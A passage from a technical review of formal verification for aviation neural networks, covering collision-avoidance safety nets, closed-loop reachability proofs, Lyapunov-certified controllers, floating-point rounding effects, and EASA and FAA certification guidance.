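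Rounding can also make an encounter look less urgent than it is. The HCAS grid has no distances between 5,000 and 7,000 feet, so the system treats an intruder at 6,100 feet as if it were 7,000 feet away. The grid also has no values of τ between 40 and 60 seconds, so 51 seconds becomes 60. The small-aircraft system that Irfan and colleagues analysed avoids this problem for τ by always rounding it down.

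Neither safety net fully reproduces the original system between grid points, because that system interpolates the scores. Suppose the highest score is best, and weak left, "clear of conflict" and weak right score 10, 8 and 0 at one grid point and 0, 8 and 10 at the next. The table advises weak left at the first point and weak right at the second. Halfway between them, the interpolated scores are 5, 8 and 5, so the original system would advise "clear of conflict". The box rule forbids that advice there, and rounding to the nearest grid point never produces it.

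One-hot networks don't learn scores, so they cannot interpolate them or supply the scores that ACAS Xu averages when its sensor readings are uncertain. Christensen and colleagues note that dropping the scores does not change the advisory at the grid points. Away from those points, the reduction in size changes how the system handles uncertainty, and the study does not measure how this affects encounters.

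### Is the combined system really smaller?

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB of memory that ACAS X would need, and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But HCAS and VCAS are much simpler than ACAS X, so this comparison overstates the reduction.

The savings are much smaller when HCAS is compared with its own table. That table stores five four-byte scores at each of its 2.15 million points and takes up about 41 MiB. The safety net and its networks take up about one-ninth of that space. Because the system rounds its inputs and uses only the best advisory, developers could instead store one byte per point in a fixed order, without coordinates. That list would give the same advisories in about 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net and its networks. For VCAS, the list would take about 35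 MiB, compared with 223 MiB for the published system and 20 MiB for the compact version.

The HCAS networks save no memory in this form. Each has about 21,000 parameters, which take 84 kB, while the 53,792 advisories it reproduces would fit in 54 kB. The study shows that the construction works, but justifying its use on aircraft would require larger tables, where networks could save more memory.

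Larger tables also mean more errors to store. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full operating range of ACAS Xu, divided as finely as in HCAS, would have about 1.2 billion grid points per network. At the same error rate of 0.35 per cent, 4.2 million of those points would have to be stored for each network. Each stored point takes 21 bytes for its five coordinates and an advisory, so the total would be about 88 MB per network and 3.5 GB for 40 networks. That is far less than the 48 GB needed to store one byte for every grid point, but far more than the 512 MB available on one current flight management computer. Numbering the grid points instead of storing their coordinates would reduce the total to about 840 MB. The real error rate could be higher or lower, and Christensen and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the size of a certified system.

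### Components without a reference table

A safety net needs a correct answer for every grid point or box. Collision-avoidance systems have these answers because their designers computed the tables before anyone trained a network. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) uses ACAS Xu as the example for its certification argument.

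For the braking-distance surrogate, developers could compute a table by running the slower engineering model in advance. Because the distance is monotonic in the inputs, they could round each input in the direction that lengthens the distance, so rounding would never make the table's distance shorter than the engineering model's. Even with only six inputs, a fine grid would take many runs of the model. For the stress surrogate, even two values for each of the 216 inputs would give about 10⁶⁵ grid points.

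Camera networks have no such table. The Airbus runway classifier reads 1,024 grey pixels with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has 2,467 digits. Developers could store the images on which the classifier is known to fail, but a new photograph would almost never match a stored one exactly. A safety net for camera images would need a second, trusted way to recognise the object, which is the problem the network was meant to solve.

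Bak and Tran found the neural-network version of an early ACAS Xu prototype unsafe when they included the aircraft's movement in their analysis. Even where a table exists, a safety net would remove only those dangers that arise because the network departs from the table. If the table gives bad advice in some encounter, the safety net overrides the network with that advice, even where the network's answer is better.

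## Does a guarantee about the network make the flight path safe?

A guarantee about single outputs does not make the flight path safe, because an encounter consists of many advisories in a row. Each advisory changes the positions of the aircraft, and the network computes the next one from the new positions. Researchers therefore also analyse the network and the aircraft together, as a closed loop. They have proved the loop safe for HCAS, VCAS and a few ACAS Xu encounters, under favourable assumptions about the pilot, the intruder and the sensors. They have also found encounters in which the ACAS Xu networks fail.

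Checking each output separately is not enough to show that the flight path is safe. Suppose a controller changes the aircraft's altitude once a second by −2.5 times the deviation from the planned altitude. For every input, it correctly commands a descent when the aircraft is too high and a climb when it is too low. But an aircraft that starts 100 feet too high will be 150 feet too low after one second and 225 feet too high after two, and the error keeps growing. Conversely, a wrong advisory may do no harm if the system corrects it in time.

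### Unsafe entries in the ACAS X table

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) checks the lookup table of ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft. ACAS Xa gives only vertical advisories, which are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, where two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

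The team modelled the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with separate decisions. For each advisory, they derived a safe region, the set of intruder positions from which following the advisory cannot lead to a near mid-air collision. Suppose the ownship has the vertical rate v and receives the advisory to climb at the rate c or faster. If the pilot accelerates upwards at a, the ownship's height changes by at least

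v·t + a·t²/2

after t seconds, until it reaches the rate c and continues at that rate. An intruder is safe if it is more than 100 feet below this path whenever it is within 500 feet horizontally. Jeannin and colleagues proved the general formula with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, and then compared it with the table's advisory at each of 648.6 billion points.

At 15.2 billion points (2.3 per cent), the table's advisory could lead to a near mid-air collision even though a safe advisory existed. This assumes the pilot reacts after three seconds; with an immediate reaction, the share was 2.4 per cent. The increase is probably because a faster reaction makes a safe advisory available at more points, and only points with a safe advisory count as counterexamples.

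Neither figure is a collision rate. The points are not weighted by how often they occur, and the model assumes that the pilot follows each advisory for the rest of the encounter, whereas ACAS X might correct that advisory later. The model also assumes perfect measurements, no turns by either aircraft and an intruder with a constant vertical rate.

In one counterexample, the ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above it is descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. Without an advisory, they would pass each other's altitude after 12 seconds, 1,840 feet apart horizontally. The table's entry for this situation is "do not climb". The ownship therefore levels off about 155 feet higher, and the intruder descends to its altitude after about 21 seconds, when they are only about 240 feet apart horizontally.

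The cause was an inaccurate estimate of the time until the aircraft meet, and the developers began to improve that part of the system. Jeannin and colleagues report that their counterexamples had already led to other design improvements, but they give no figures for a corrected table. Formal methods thus changed the design of an industrial system, though the component was a table rather than a learned model.

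They and the developers also discussed a check that would replace any advisory outside its safe region with a safe one. The same check could protect a network, because the proof does not depend on how the system chose the advisory.

### Safe regions for networks

Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied these regions to nine VCAS networks in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019). They first relaxed the condition that a single advisory must be safe for the rest of the encounter. An advisory is "safeable" if the aircraft can follow it for one second and still avoid a collision by switching to the strongest available reversal or strengthening. If the system always gives a safeable advisory, an intruder that starts in the safeable region never comes too close.

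The boundaries of these regions are curved, but the verifier Reluplex accepts only linear conditions. The team therefore replaced the curves with straight segments that slightly enlarge the unsafe side, and divided the area into narrow slices. For each slice, Reluplex searched for an input on which the network gives an unsafeable advisory even though a safeable one exists. In 11 hours, it found counterexamples in 3,957 of 42,032 queries (9.4 per cent). In a separate test, using finer or coarser segments hardly changed the number of counterexamples, so the approximation does not explain most of them.

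In about two thirds of the counterexamples, the network advised "clear of conflict". Some are plainly dangerous, with a collision only seconds away. Others result from the requirement itself. In some encounters, the region where "climb" is safeable and the region where "descend" is safeable meet at a single point, so the network would have to switch its advice exactly there. A trained network will always miss that point by a little. Julian and colleagues propose checking only places where at least two advisories are safeable, which leaves the network some room to switch. Their analysis does not include pilot delay. They suggest using the counterexamples to refine the networks but do not report doing so.

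### Following a set of states through an encounter

Reachability analysis avoids the need for a separate safe region for each advisory. It starts with a set of possible states and computes every state that could follow, second by second. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, divide the states into small boxes called cells. One cycle for VCAS works as follows, with illustrative numbers for the cell:

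1. **Cell.** An intruder in level flight is 300 to 320 feet above the ownship, which is climbing at 10 to 12 feet per second.
2. **Advisories.** The verifier ReluVal determines which advisories the network can give anywhere in the cell. Suppose it finds "descend" and "clear of conflict". The analysis then allows both at every point of the cell.
3. **Motion.** If h is the height difference, v the ownship's climb rate and a its acceleration, the values one second later are h′ = h − v − a/2 and v′ = v + a. For "descend", a is −12.2 feet per second squared, so h′ lies between 294.1 and 316.1 feet and v′ between −2.2 and −0.2 feet per second. For "clear of conflict", a lies between −3 and 3, so h′ lies between 286.5 and 311.5 feet and v′ between 7 and 15 feet per second.
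4. **Next cells.** Every cell that overlaps one of these two boxes counts as reachable. The time τ falls by one second and the cycle starts again.

The analysis begins with all cells at the largest τ and adds cells at the edge of the sensor range in every cycle, because an intruder may appear late. After τ reaches zero, the analysis continues until the set of reachable cells stops changing. If the set contains no cell with a near mid-air collision by then, no such collision can occur under the stated assumptions. But the set is always somewhat too large, because step 2 allows every advisory everywhere in the cell and step 4 adds whole cells. A collision cell in the set may therefore be a false alarm.

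For VCAS, the analysis used 653,600 cells and 5.5 hours of processor time. HCAS needed 74.1 million cells and 227 hours. Both systems were provably safe when the pilot responded at once and exactly as modelled, with a level-flying intruder for VCAS and a straight-flying one for HCAS. The vertical separation in VCAS was at least 390 feet when τ reached zero, and the horizontal separation in HCAS was at least 1,046 feet. Julian and Kochenderfer then relaxed the assumptions:

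| Assumption | VCAS | HCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot or intruder deviates from the model | Proved for pilot deviations up to 5 ft/s² | Not proved at first; proved for turn rates within 0.2°/s after retraining |
| Pilot reacts up to 3 seconds late | Not proved at first; proved with a limit on reversals | Not reported |
| Position error of up to 5% of the distance | Not reported | Not proved |
| Intruder as fast as the ownship | Not reported | Not proved |

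The tolerance in VCAS is fairly generous. It covers every acceleration the system's designers expected after a climb or descend advisory. After "clear of conflict", it covers accelerations of up to 8 feet per second squared in either direction, while the design allows for up to 10.7. HCAS has much less margin. Its design allows for intruder turns of up to 1 degree per second, five times the rate for which the retrained networks were proved safe.

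Two of these proofs required a design change. With a three-second pilot delay, VCAS could reverse its advice repeatedly. If the intruder is just above, the system advises a descent, but the pilot may still be following an older advisory to climb. The ownship then passes above the intruder, and the system switches to "climb" just as the pilot begins to descend. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that blocks a second reversal, and the analysis then succeeded without any change to the network.

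For HCAS, researchers reduced the penalty for alerting, computed a new table and trained new networks on it. This is one of the few before-and-after comparisons of an aircraft network in the closed loop. The new system keeps more distance because the table is better, but it also alerts more often. The study does not report how many extra alerts there were.

Sensor error remains an unsolved problem for HCAS. When the cells were enlarged to allow for a 5 per cent position error, many of them contained both "strong left" and "strong right", whatever the previous advisory was. The system could therefore alternate between the two until the aircraft came too close. The paper's introduction suggests that it proves safety under sensor error, but the reported experiment failed to do so. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest heavier penalties for reversals or a rule like the one for VCAS, but did not test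 either on HCAS.

### Encounters with the ACAS Xu networks

In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues analysed the ACAS Xu networks in ten encounters between two aircraft at the same altitude. Only five of the 45 networks are active in this case, one for each previous advisory. The ownship could start anywhere in an area 10,000 feet by 400 feet and received a new advisory every two seconds.

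Two verifiers, NNV and nnenum, proved that the ownship stays safe in all ten encounters. Both use star sets, which can have slanted sides and so can represent how position and heading depend on each other. According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, an earlier interval-based method could verify only 75 per cent of the area in seven of the encounters. The number of sets also depends on how the program handles cells with several possible advisories. If two are possible at each step, combining every advisory with every set of positions gives 781,250 sets after ten steps, compared with 512 if each set is kept with the advisory that produced it.

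On average, nnenum needed 172 seconds per encounter and NNV about 39 hours. NNV therefore took roughly 820 times as long, although the paper reports a difference of about four orders of magnitude. The tools also did not model exactly the same system. In 1,000 simulations of an intruder approaching from behind, the ownship's sideways position differed between the tools by 243 feet on average. The aircraft were far enough apart that both tools reached the same verdict, but the difference in position shows that a closed-loop proof depends on the model of the aircraft as well as the network.

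The ten encounters cover a small part of what ACAS Xu has to handle. The speeds are constant, the intruder flies straight, the network receives exact positions, and the ownship follows every advisory immediately. In nine of the encounters, the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues did not intend the ten encounters to cover the whole range of states.

Bak and Tran found the early ACAS Xu networks unsafe using backward reachability, which starts from collisions and looks for earlier states that lead to them. In one encounter they list step by step, the intruder approaches from behind while the network keeps advising right turns. The distance falls from 4,208 to 1,787 feet in 11 seconds, with five seconds left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The relative heading changes by exactly 1.5 degrees in each second of "weak right" and 3 degrees in each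 second of "strong right". The intruder is therefore flying straight and the ownship is following the advice immediately, so neither a slow pilot nor a turning intruder explains the failure.

This finding is consistent with the ten successful proofs, in which τ stays at zero throughout. In the part of Bak and Tran's listed encounter that covers these 11 seconds, τ counts down and the system switches between four networks.

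Sensor noise is harder to include. In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues combine nnenum with Verse, a program that computes reachable sets for several aircraft, and add random noise to the intruder's measured position. The intruder never reacts to the ownship. Verse uses simulations to estimate how strongly the flight path depends on the starting state, and the estimate is correct only with a stated probability. The result is therefore weaker than a proof for every possible path, even though nnenum analyses the network exactly where needed.

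### Training a controller together with its certificate

In all the studies above, developers trained the network first and analysed the flight path afterwards. For controllers that hold a system near a target state, they can instead train the network together with a certificate, a second function that proves the closed loop stable. The most common certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe by two conditions. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step:

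V(g(x)) < V(x),

where g(x) is the state that follows x. A verifier checks the second condition over a whole region of states. Close to the target both sides are almost equal, so it allows a small tolerance there. If the condition holds wherever V(x) ≤ ρ, the system can never leave that region once it is inside.

For the altitude controller, let x be the deviation from the planned altitude and let the command be −k·x. The next deviation is (1 − k)·x. With V(x) = x², the condition becomes (1 − k)² < 1, which holds for k between 0 and 2. It fails for k = 2.5, used in the first example, because V is multiplied by 2.25 at every step.

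Developers can train such a pair on counterexamples or use certified training, applied here to the Lyapunov condition instead of the answers for single inputs. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) combines certified training with splitting regions, which tightens the bounds, as in ART. For the altitude controller with k = 0.4 and deviations between 1 and 2, the new V is at most 0.36 × 4 = 1.44 and the old V is at least 1, so interval bounds cannot prove that V falls. If the program splits the range at 1.5, both proofs succeed, because the new V is at most 0.81 and the old V at least 1 in the lower half, and the new V is at most 1.44 and the old V at least 2.25 in the upper half.

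Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, use counterexamples and prove more than stability. Their certificate also limits the response to disturbances such as gusts. If dₜ is the disturbance and eₜ the deviation at step t, it guarantees

Σ |eₜ|² ≤ γ² · Σ |dₜ|² + V(x₀),

where x₀ is the starting state. The total deviation can therefore exceed its starting allowance only in proportion to the disturbance, and the constant γ sets that proportion.

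The training program searches for states and disturbances that violate the conditions, partly at random and partly by following the slope of the violation. It then adjusts the controller and the certificate together to remove the violations. Another term in the loss rewards a larger region, and the program extends the search area after several rounds without a violation. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks the trained controller and certificate and finds the largest region in which the proof succeeds.

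The team tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright. In one experiment a disturbance acts on the motor's torque, and in the other the torque may differ from the command by up to 25 per cent. The table gives the size of the certified region, measured as angle times angular speed:

| | Disturbed torque | Uncertain torque |
|---|---|---|
| Original controller, older method | 0.16 | 0.80 |
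| Original controller, α,β-CROWN | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Certificate trained, controller unchanged | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Controller and certificate trained | 12.5 | 8.1 |

The older method replaces the curved parts of the model with quadratic limits and solves the resulting matrix inequalities. The final region in the first experiment is 78 times larger than the one this method certifies. Most of the gain came from changing the verifier, which alone made the region 51 times larger for the same controller and certificate. Training then enlarged the region by 52 per cent, and by 35 per cent in the second experiment. In both experiments, training only the certificate produced more than half of that increase.

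The whole procedure took 32 minutes in the first experiment and 115 in the second, compared with about two seconds for the older method. The pendulum has two state variables and the controller adds two more. Junnarkar and colleagues did not test an aircraft component, so their results do not show whether the method would work for a flight controller with many more states.

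## Would such a proof hold on flight hardware and count towards certification?

A proof about a trained network holds on flight hardware only if it leaves enough margin for the numerical changes deployment causes, or if it covers the exact version that flies. Most of the proofs described so far concern an idealised network that computes with exact arithmetic. European guidance names formal methods as possible evidence for certification, but no authority appears to have approved an aircraft network that developers made more robust with these methods.

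### From the trained network to the flight computer

Developers train a network on powerful computers and then adapt it to run on a small one. They convert it to another file format and may compress it by removing weights (pruning) or storing numbers in fewer bits (quantisation). A compiler then translates it into machine code. EASA calls the version that runs on the aircraft the inference model. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that differences between the training and onboard environments can introduce subtle discrepancies.

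Even a tiny discrepancy can invalidate a proof. The simplest repair to the two-neuron network lowered both output weights from 1 to 0.8, so that the output never exceeds the limit of 0.8 for x between −1 and 1. The output is exactly 0.8 at x = 1, which leaves no margin. If the flight computer stores weights in steps of 1/256, it rounds 0.8 to 205/256 ≈ 0.8008, and the output at x = 1 breaks the requirement. The common 32-bit floating-point format also rounds 0.8 up, to about 0.800000012, though so small an excess would rarely matter.

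A margin solves the problem. Let f be the network in the proof, f̂ the inference model and η a limit on the difference between them throughout the region:

|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ η.

A proof that f(x) ≤ c − η then guarantees that f̂(x) ≤ c. In the example, rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, or 1/512, so η is just under 0.002. A repair that lowers the weights to 0.798 therefore still holds after rounding. In a classifier, the best score must exceed every other score by more than 2η, because rounding can lower the best score by up to η and raise another by the same amount.

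Minimal repairs are especially vulnerable because they usually leave some output exactly on the limit. Both Goldberger et al. and Sotoudeh and Thakur looked for the smallest weight change that meets the requirement. Developers can avoid this problem by using c − η instead of c as the limit in the linear programme.

In a deep network η is larger, because each layer passes on the previous layer's error and adds its own. If every layer has the Lipschitz constant L and adds a rounding error of at most r, the error after layer k is at most

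ηₖ = L·ηₖ₋₁ + r.

With r = 0.001 and six layers, this limit is 0.006 for L = 1 and 0.063 for L = 2. Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant therefore protects it against rounding as well as changes in the input.

Rounding can also break monotonicity. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with softsign(x) = x/(1 + |x|), the activation function that Ducoffe describes as common in avionics code. In exact arithmetic, softsign always rises with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, softsign(15) is 0.9375, but softsign(15.00000286) is about 0.93749994. This happens because 32-bit numbers near 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, so the denominator is rounded up from 16.00000286 to 16.00000381 and grows proportionally more than the numerator.

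The drop is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, too small to matter for a braking distance or a bearing's remaining life. But it makes the requirement false as written, even for a network whose weights all have the right sign. Developers can correct the requirement by allowing a violation of up to 2η, the most that rounding can cause in a network that is monotonic in exact arithmetic.

### How often does rounding change a result?

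Rounding has already affected the annual contest for neural-network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so it could break the requirement on the machine that found it but meet it on the machine that checked it. The organisers therefore scored the results twice, first exactly and then with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, five of the seven tools had fewer proofs accepted. Four of them lost between 2 and 19 proofs each, and SobolBox lost 382. The winner, α,β-CROWN, kept all 1,493.

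The rejected proofs may have been correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance can turn an output that meets the requirement into a violation. If an output may not exceed 1.5, a network that reaches 1.4999995 meets the requirement, but a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ makes this a violation. In 2026 the organisers therefore required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, and computed its output in one fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but the counterexample cannot be used to refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases have no answer that holds for every implementation.

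An aircraft manufacturer has an advantage because it knows which implementation will fly and can run a borderline counterexample on the flight computer, but it cannot check a proof that way.

The alternative is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers, which take rounding into account, on 912 tasks written in C. The tasks range from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and the correct verdicts were known in advance. Within 15 minutes of processor time per task, the tools on average returned a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the tasks, an incorrect one on 3 per cent and none on the rest, so more than a fifth of their verdicts were wrong.

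For safety, the type of error matters more than this average. Of the 225 wrong answers, 215 were false alarms and 10, all from the tool PeSCo, were faulty programs reported as safe. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, but they ran the public version without changes. None of the tools could reliably check more than one layer at a time, so they are not yet a way to verify a whole aircraft network.

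The same study suggests that rounding rarely removes a clear violation. Manino and colleagues translated networks from earlier verification studies into C and reran the known counterexamples. In 206 of 208 tasks, at least one counterexample still broke the requirement. They had no comparable check for the tasks with proofs, so the share of proofs that would still hold after translation is unknown.

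### Ways to close the gap

A margin is the remedy that takes the least work, provided that developers can prove a limit η on the difference between the outputs of the trained network and the inference model. A verifier can compute such a limit by analysing the two together.

Some verifiers also guard against rounding errors in their own calculations. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds remain sound in floating-point arithmetic; the tool came third in the 2025 and 2026 competitions. A verifier can do this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This protects only the verifier's calculation, so avionics developers still have to show that the proof covers the arithmetic on the aircraft.

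The most direct remedy is to quantise first and then verify the result. In the two-neuron example, a repair restricted to multiples of 1/256 would give 204/256 ≈ 0.797, and the proof would apply to the weights stored on the aircraft. Integer arithmetic also makes the proof easier to transfer to flight hardware, because integer sums do not depend on the order of the terms unless a number becomes too large to store. A compiler or graphics processor may change that order, which can alter a floating-point sum. For small finite grids, developers can run every case on the flight computer, as Jia and Rinard propose.

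### EASA's objectives

*Formal Methods and DO 178C* (Cofer, 2012) defines certification as an authority's legal recognition that a product complies with the requirements. For conventional airborne software, developers follow the DO-178C standard and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. This measure reveals little about a neural network because, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can reach 100 per cent coverage.

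EASA therefore sets separate objectives for learned components in Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024. These are the ones most relevant to robustness:

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Formal methods named? |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Provide quantifiable generalisation bounds | No |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithms | No |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model over the whole operational design domain | No |
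| LM-13 | Verify the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions | Yes, as promising |
| LM-14 | Verify the generalisation bounds with the test data | No |
| IMP-06 | Verify that no conversion, optimisation or implementation step has adversely altered the model's defined properties | Yes, as an example of a method likely to be necessary |
| IMP-09 | Verify the stability of the inference model | No |
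| IMP-10 | Verify the robustness of the inference model in adverse conditions | No |

The objectives are guidance and not yet rules, and the applicant chooses the acceptable levels of stability and robustness. The size of the input changes, δ, has to represent the operational design domain, so even a correct proof would count for little towards certification if its δ were arbitrary.

LM-12 covers the whole domain, so it is difficult to meet with local proofs such as those for the Airbus stress surrogate and the Collins Aerospace bearing estimator, which apply only near test points. Sign constraints and Lipschitz limits hold for every input, and a map made by partitioning can cover a large part of the domain if the network has few inputs. But EASA also expects applicants to support LM-12 with verification cases for nominal conditions and edge cases, so it does not require a mathematical proof.

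Formal methods have the clearest role in objective IMP-06, for which a proved limit η would be direct evidence. Objective IMP-07 also requires applicants to analyse the differences between the computers used for training and for the inference model. EASA waives this analysis if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the target platform, which is another reason to verify the final version.

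EASA requires applicants to assess pruning or quantisation as part of training if it may change the model's behaviour. They may choose a number format or a faster algorithm later if the outputs stay within the expected tolerance. One of EASA's examples is the Winograd method for convolutions, which uses fewer multiplications. Manino and colleagues report that rounding errors accumulate in this method, so applicants need to measure its effect. EASA also considers that existing hardware guidance does not cover the complex interference and non-deterministic timing of graphics processors.

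### Generalisation bounds

Generalisation means that a model performs as well on unseen inputs as it did during development. EASA describes a bound on the gap G between the two error rates that holds with probability 1 − δ, where δ now stands for a risk and not a distance:

G < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n].

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers the type of model can reproduce.

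For neural networks, such bounds are usually too loose. An ACAS Xu benchmark network has 13,000 weights. If d were also 13,000, the bound would be 0.17, or 17 percentage points, given the average of 2.67 million table points per network and a risk of 10⁻⁹. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 1.6 billion examples.

EASA therefore also allows bounds that rely on a large separate test set and do not depend on the model's complexity. One such bound, Hoeffding's inequality, needs only about 104,000 test points to limit the gap to one percentage point with the same risk. But the points must be independent, and, like the statistical guarantee for the braking-distance surrogate, the bound depends on how the points were drawn and can hide a rare situation in which the network always fails. A formal proof covers every input in its region but does not show how often operations fall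 within that region, so neither the proof nor the bound can replace the other.

LM-11 concerns the training procedure, including the effect of random starting weights. An applicant would need to analyse the kind of instability seen in the MNIST networks that Le and Cao trained with different seeds, where the verified fractions of the best and worst networks differed by as much as 83 points.

### ForMuLA and MLEAP

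The ForMuLA project, which EASA ran with Collins Aerospace, linked formal methods to key objectives of the concept paper. The Issue 02 objectives that best fit the uses the project identified are LM-12 for stability, LM-13 for robustness and LM-10 for intended behaviour. LM-10 requires applicants to verify the trained model against its requirements. The project also used formal and statistical techniques to assess data quality.

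ForMuLA is an authority's endorsement in principle, but it has limits. The project's report explains why formal methods could be useful but does not recommend particular methods or tools. It dates from April 2023, almost a year before the final Issue 02, so its mapping probably refers to a draft. The project's demonstration was on a maintenance function, the bearing estimator.

The results fed into MLEAP, a European research project that EASA launched in May 2022 with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis. EASA expected MLEAP to refine the means of compliance for LM-04, LM-13, LM-14 and IMP-10. Bezzecchi and colleagues say its task is to find practical ways to demonstrate generalisation bounds and to assess whether verification tools are feasible.

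### Do safety nets meet the objectives by construction?

Christensen and colleagues argue that their safety net meets several of EASA's objectives by construction. Neither EASA nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appears to have assessed this claim.

The argument is most convincing for generalisation. Because the combined system rounds its inputs and developers have checked every grid point, no unseen cases remain. The instability of training also matters less, because the combined systems give the same advisories even when two random seeds produce different networks and stores.

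The construction does not guarantee stability, because the advisory can still change abruptly halfway between two grid points. LM-13 also requires showing what the system does when a sensor fails or an encounter lies outside the grid, and complete agreement with the table is not enough to establish this.

The construction also conflicts with EASA's guidance that, for safety-related applications, the test set should share no data point with the training set. Christensen and colleagues deliberately used the same points for both. EASA makes an exception for surrogates, whose test data may come entirely from a high-fidelity model, but the exception covers the data's origin, not overlap with the training set. Developers could reply that separate test data are needed only to estimate performance on unseen inputs, and that a complete grid leaves no inputs unseen. This is reasonable, but an authority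 would have to accept it.

The safety net can also fail if the flight computer rounds differently from the workstation. Suppose the network's two best scores at some grid point are 0.50001 and 0.50000 on the workstation, and the higher-scoring advisory is correct, so the program stores nothing for that point. If rounding on the flight computer reverses the order, the system gives the wrong advisory and the safety net does not correct it. Developers can prevent this by repeating the comparison on the flight computer, or by storing every point at which the lead is 2η or less.

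### Standards and rules in preparation

The guidance does not yet cover the most critical functions. Aviation standards grade components from level A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophic failure, down to level E, where an error has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only applications whose learned components contain no level A or B items. EASA also limits applications to supervised learning that ends before deployment, which excludes Boeing's collision-avoidance planner because it learned by trial and error.

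Proposed Issue 03 would extend the scope to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The consultation closed on 12 August 2026. Separate formal rulemaking is under way in response to the EU's AI Act. It includes a notice of proposed amendment on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, which does not bind applicants because it is a proposal.

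A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. It is unclear whether the committee met that date. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition covers only levels C and D. It also requires developers to check after integration that the implemented model preserves the trained model's performance, because tests of individual software or hardware items cannot establish this.

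EASA worried that the draft would arrive too late for the rulemaking, while the FAA objected that it concentrates on the development process and not on the deployed model. In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed properties for which applicants should provide evidence, including sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes. Proofs of local robustness address sensitivity directly, and the FAA's position favours proofs about the deployed model.

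For conventional software, the formal methods supplement DO-333 already allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with proofs if they show that the method is sound and justify its assumptions. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) lists engineers from Airbus and Rockwell Collins among the drafting group's members. For a neural network, DO-333 could support the soundness argument, but it does not address training data or generalisation. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning likewise states that the safety of such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance.

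Recent research for the FAA does not yet fill the gap. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) covers work from 2021 to 2024. It examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor can override the learned component, and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026) builds a structured safety argument for a level A function. The runway alignment system is an example for the method, not a product awaiting approval.

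### Approvals and flights

The closest case to an approval is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose the function as a trial because it is level D and the pilot makes the decision. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how to show that the network complies with several equipment standards.

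An approved issue paper records an agreement about the evidence but does not show that the equipment is in service. As evidence, Bezzecchi and colleagues list the network's design and intended use, its training data and process, and test results. They do not mention a formal proof, certified training or repair. They expected EASA's first formal approvals of learned components by the end of 2025, but no public record seems to show that any such approval involved a network improved by formal methods.

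Flight tests do not provide the missing evidence either. Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics* reports flights with a camera-based landing guidance system from Daedalean, a Swiss start-up, in joint research with the FAA. These flights tested the system's performance, not formal methods. Cofer's *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* describes a flight demonstration of a collision-avoidance network in which the guarantee against unintended behaviour came from run-time assurance, not from a more robust network.
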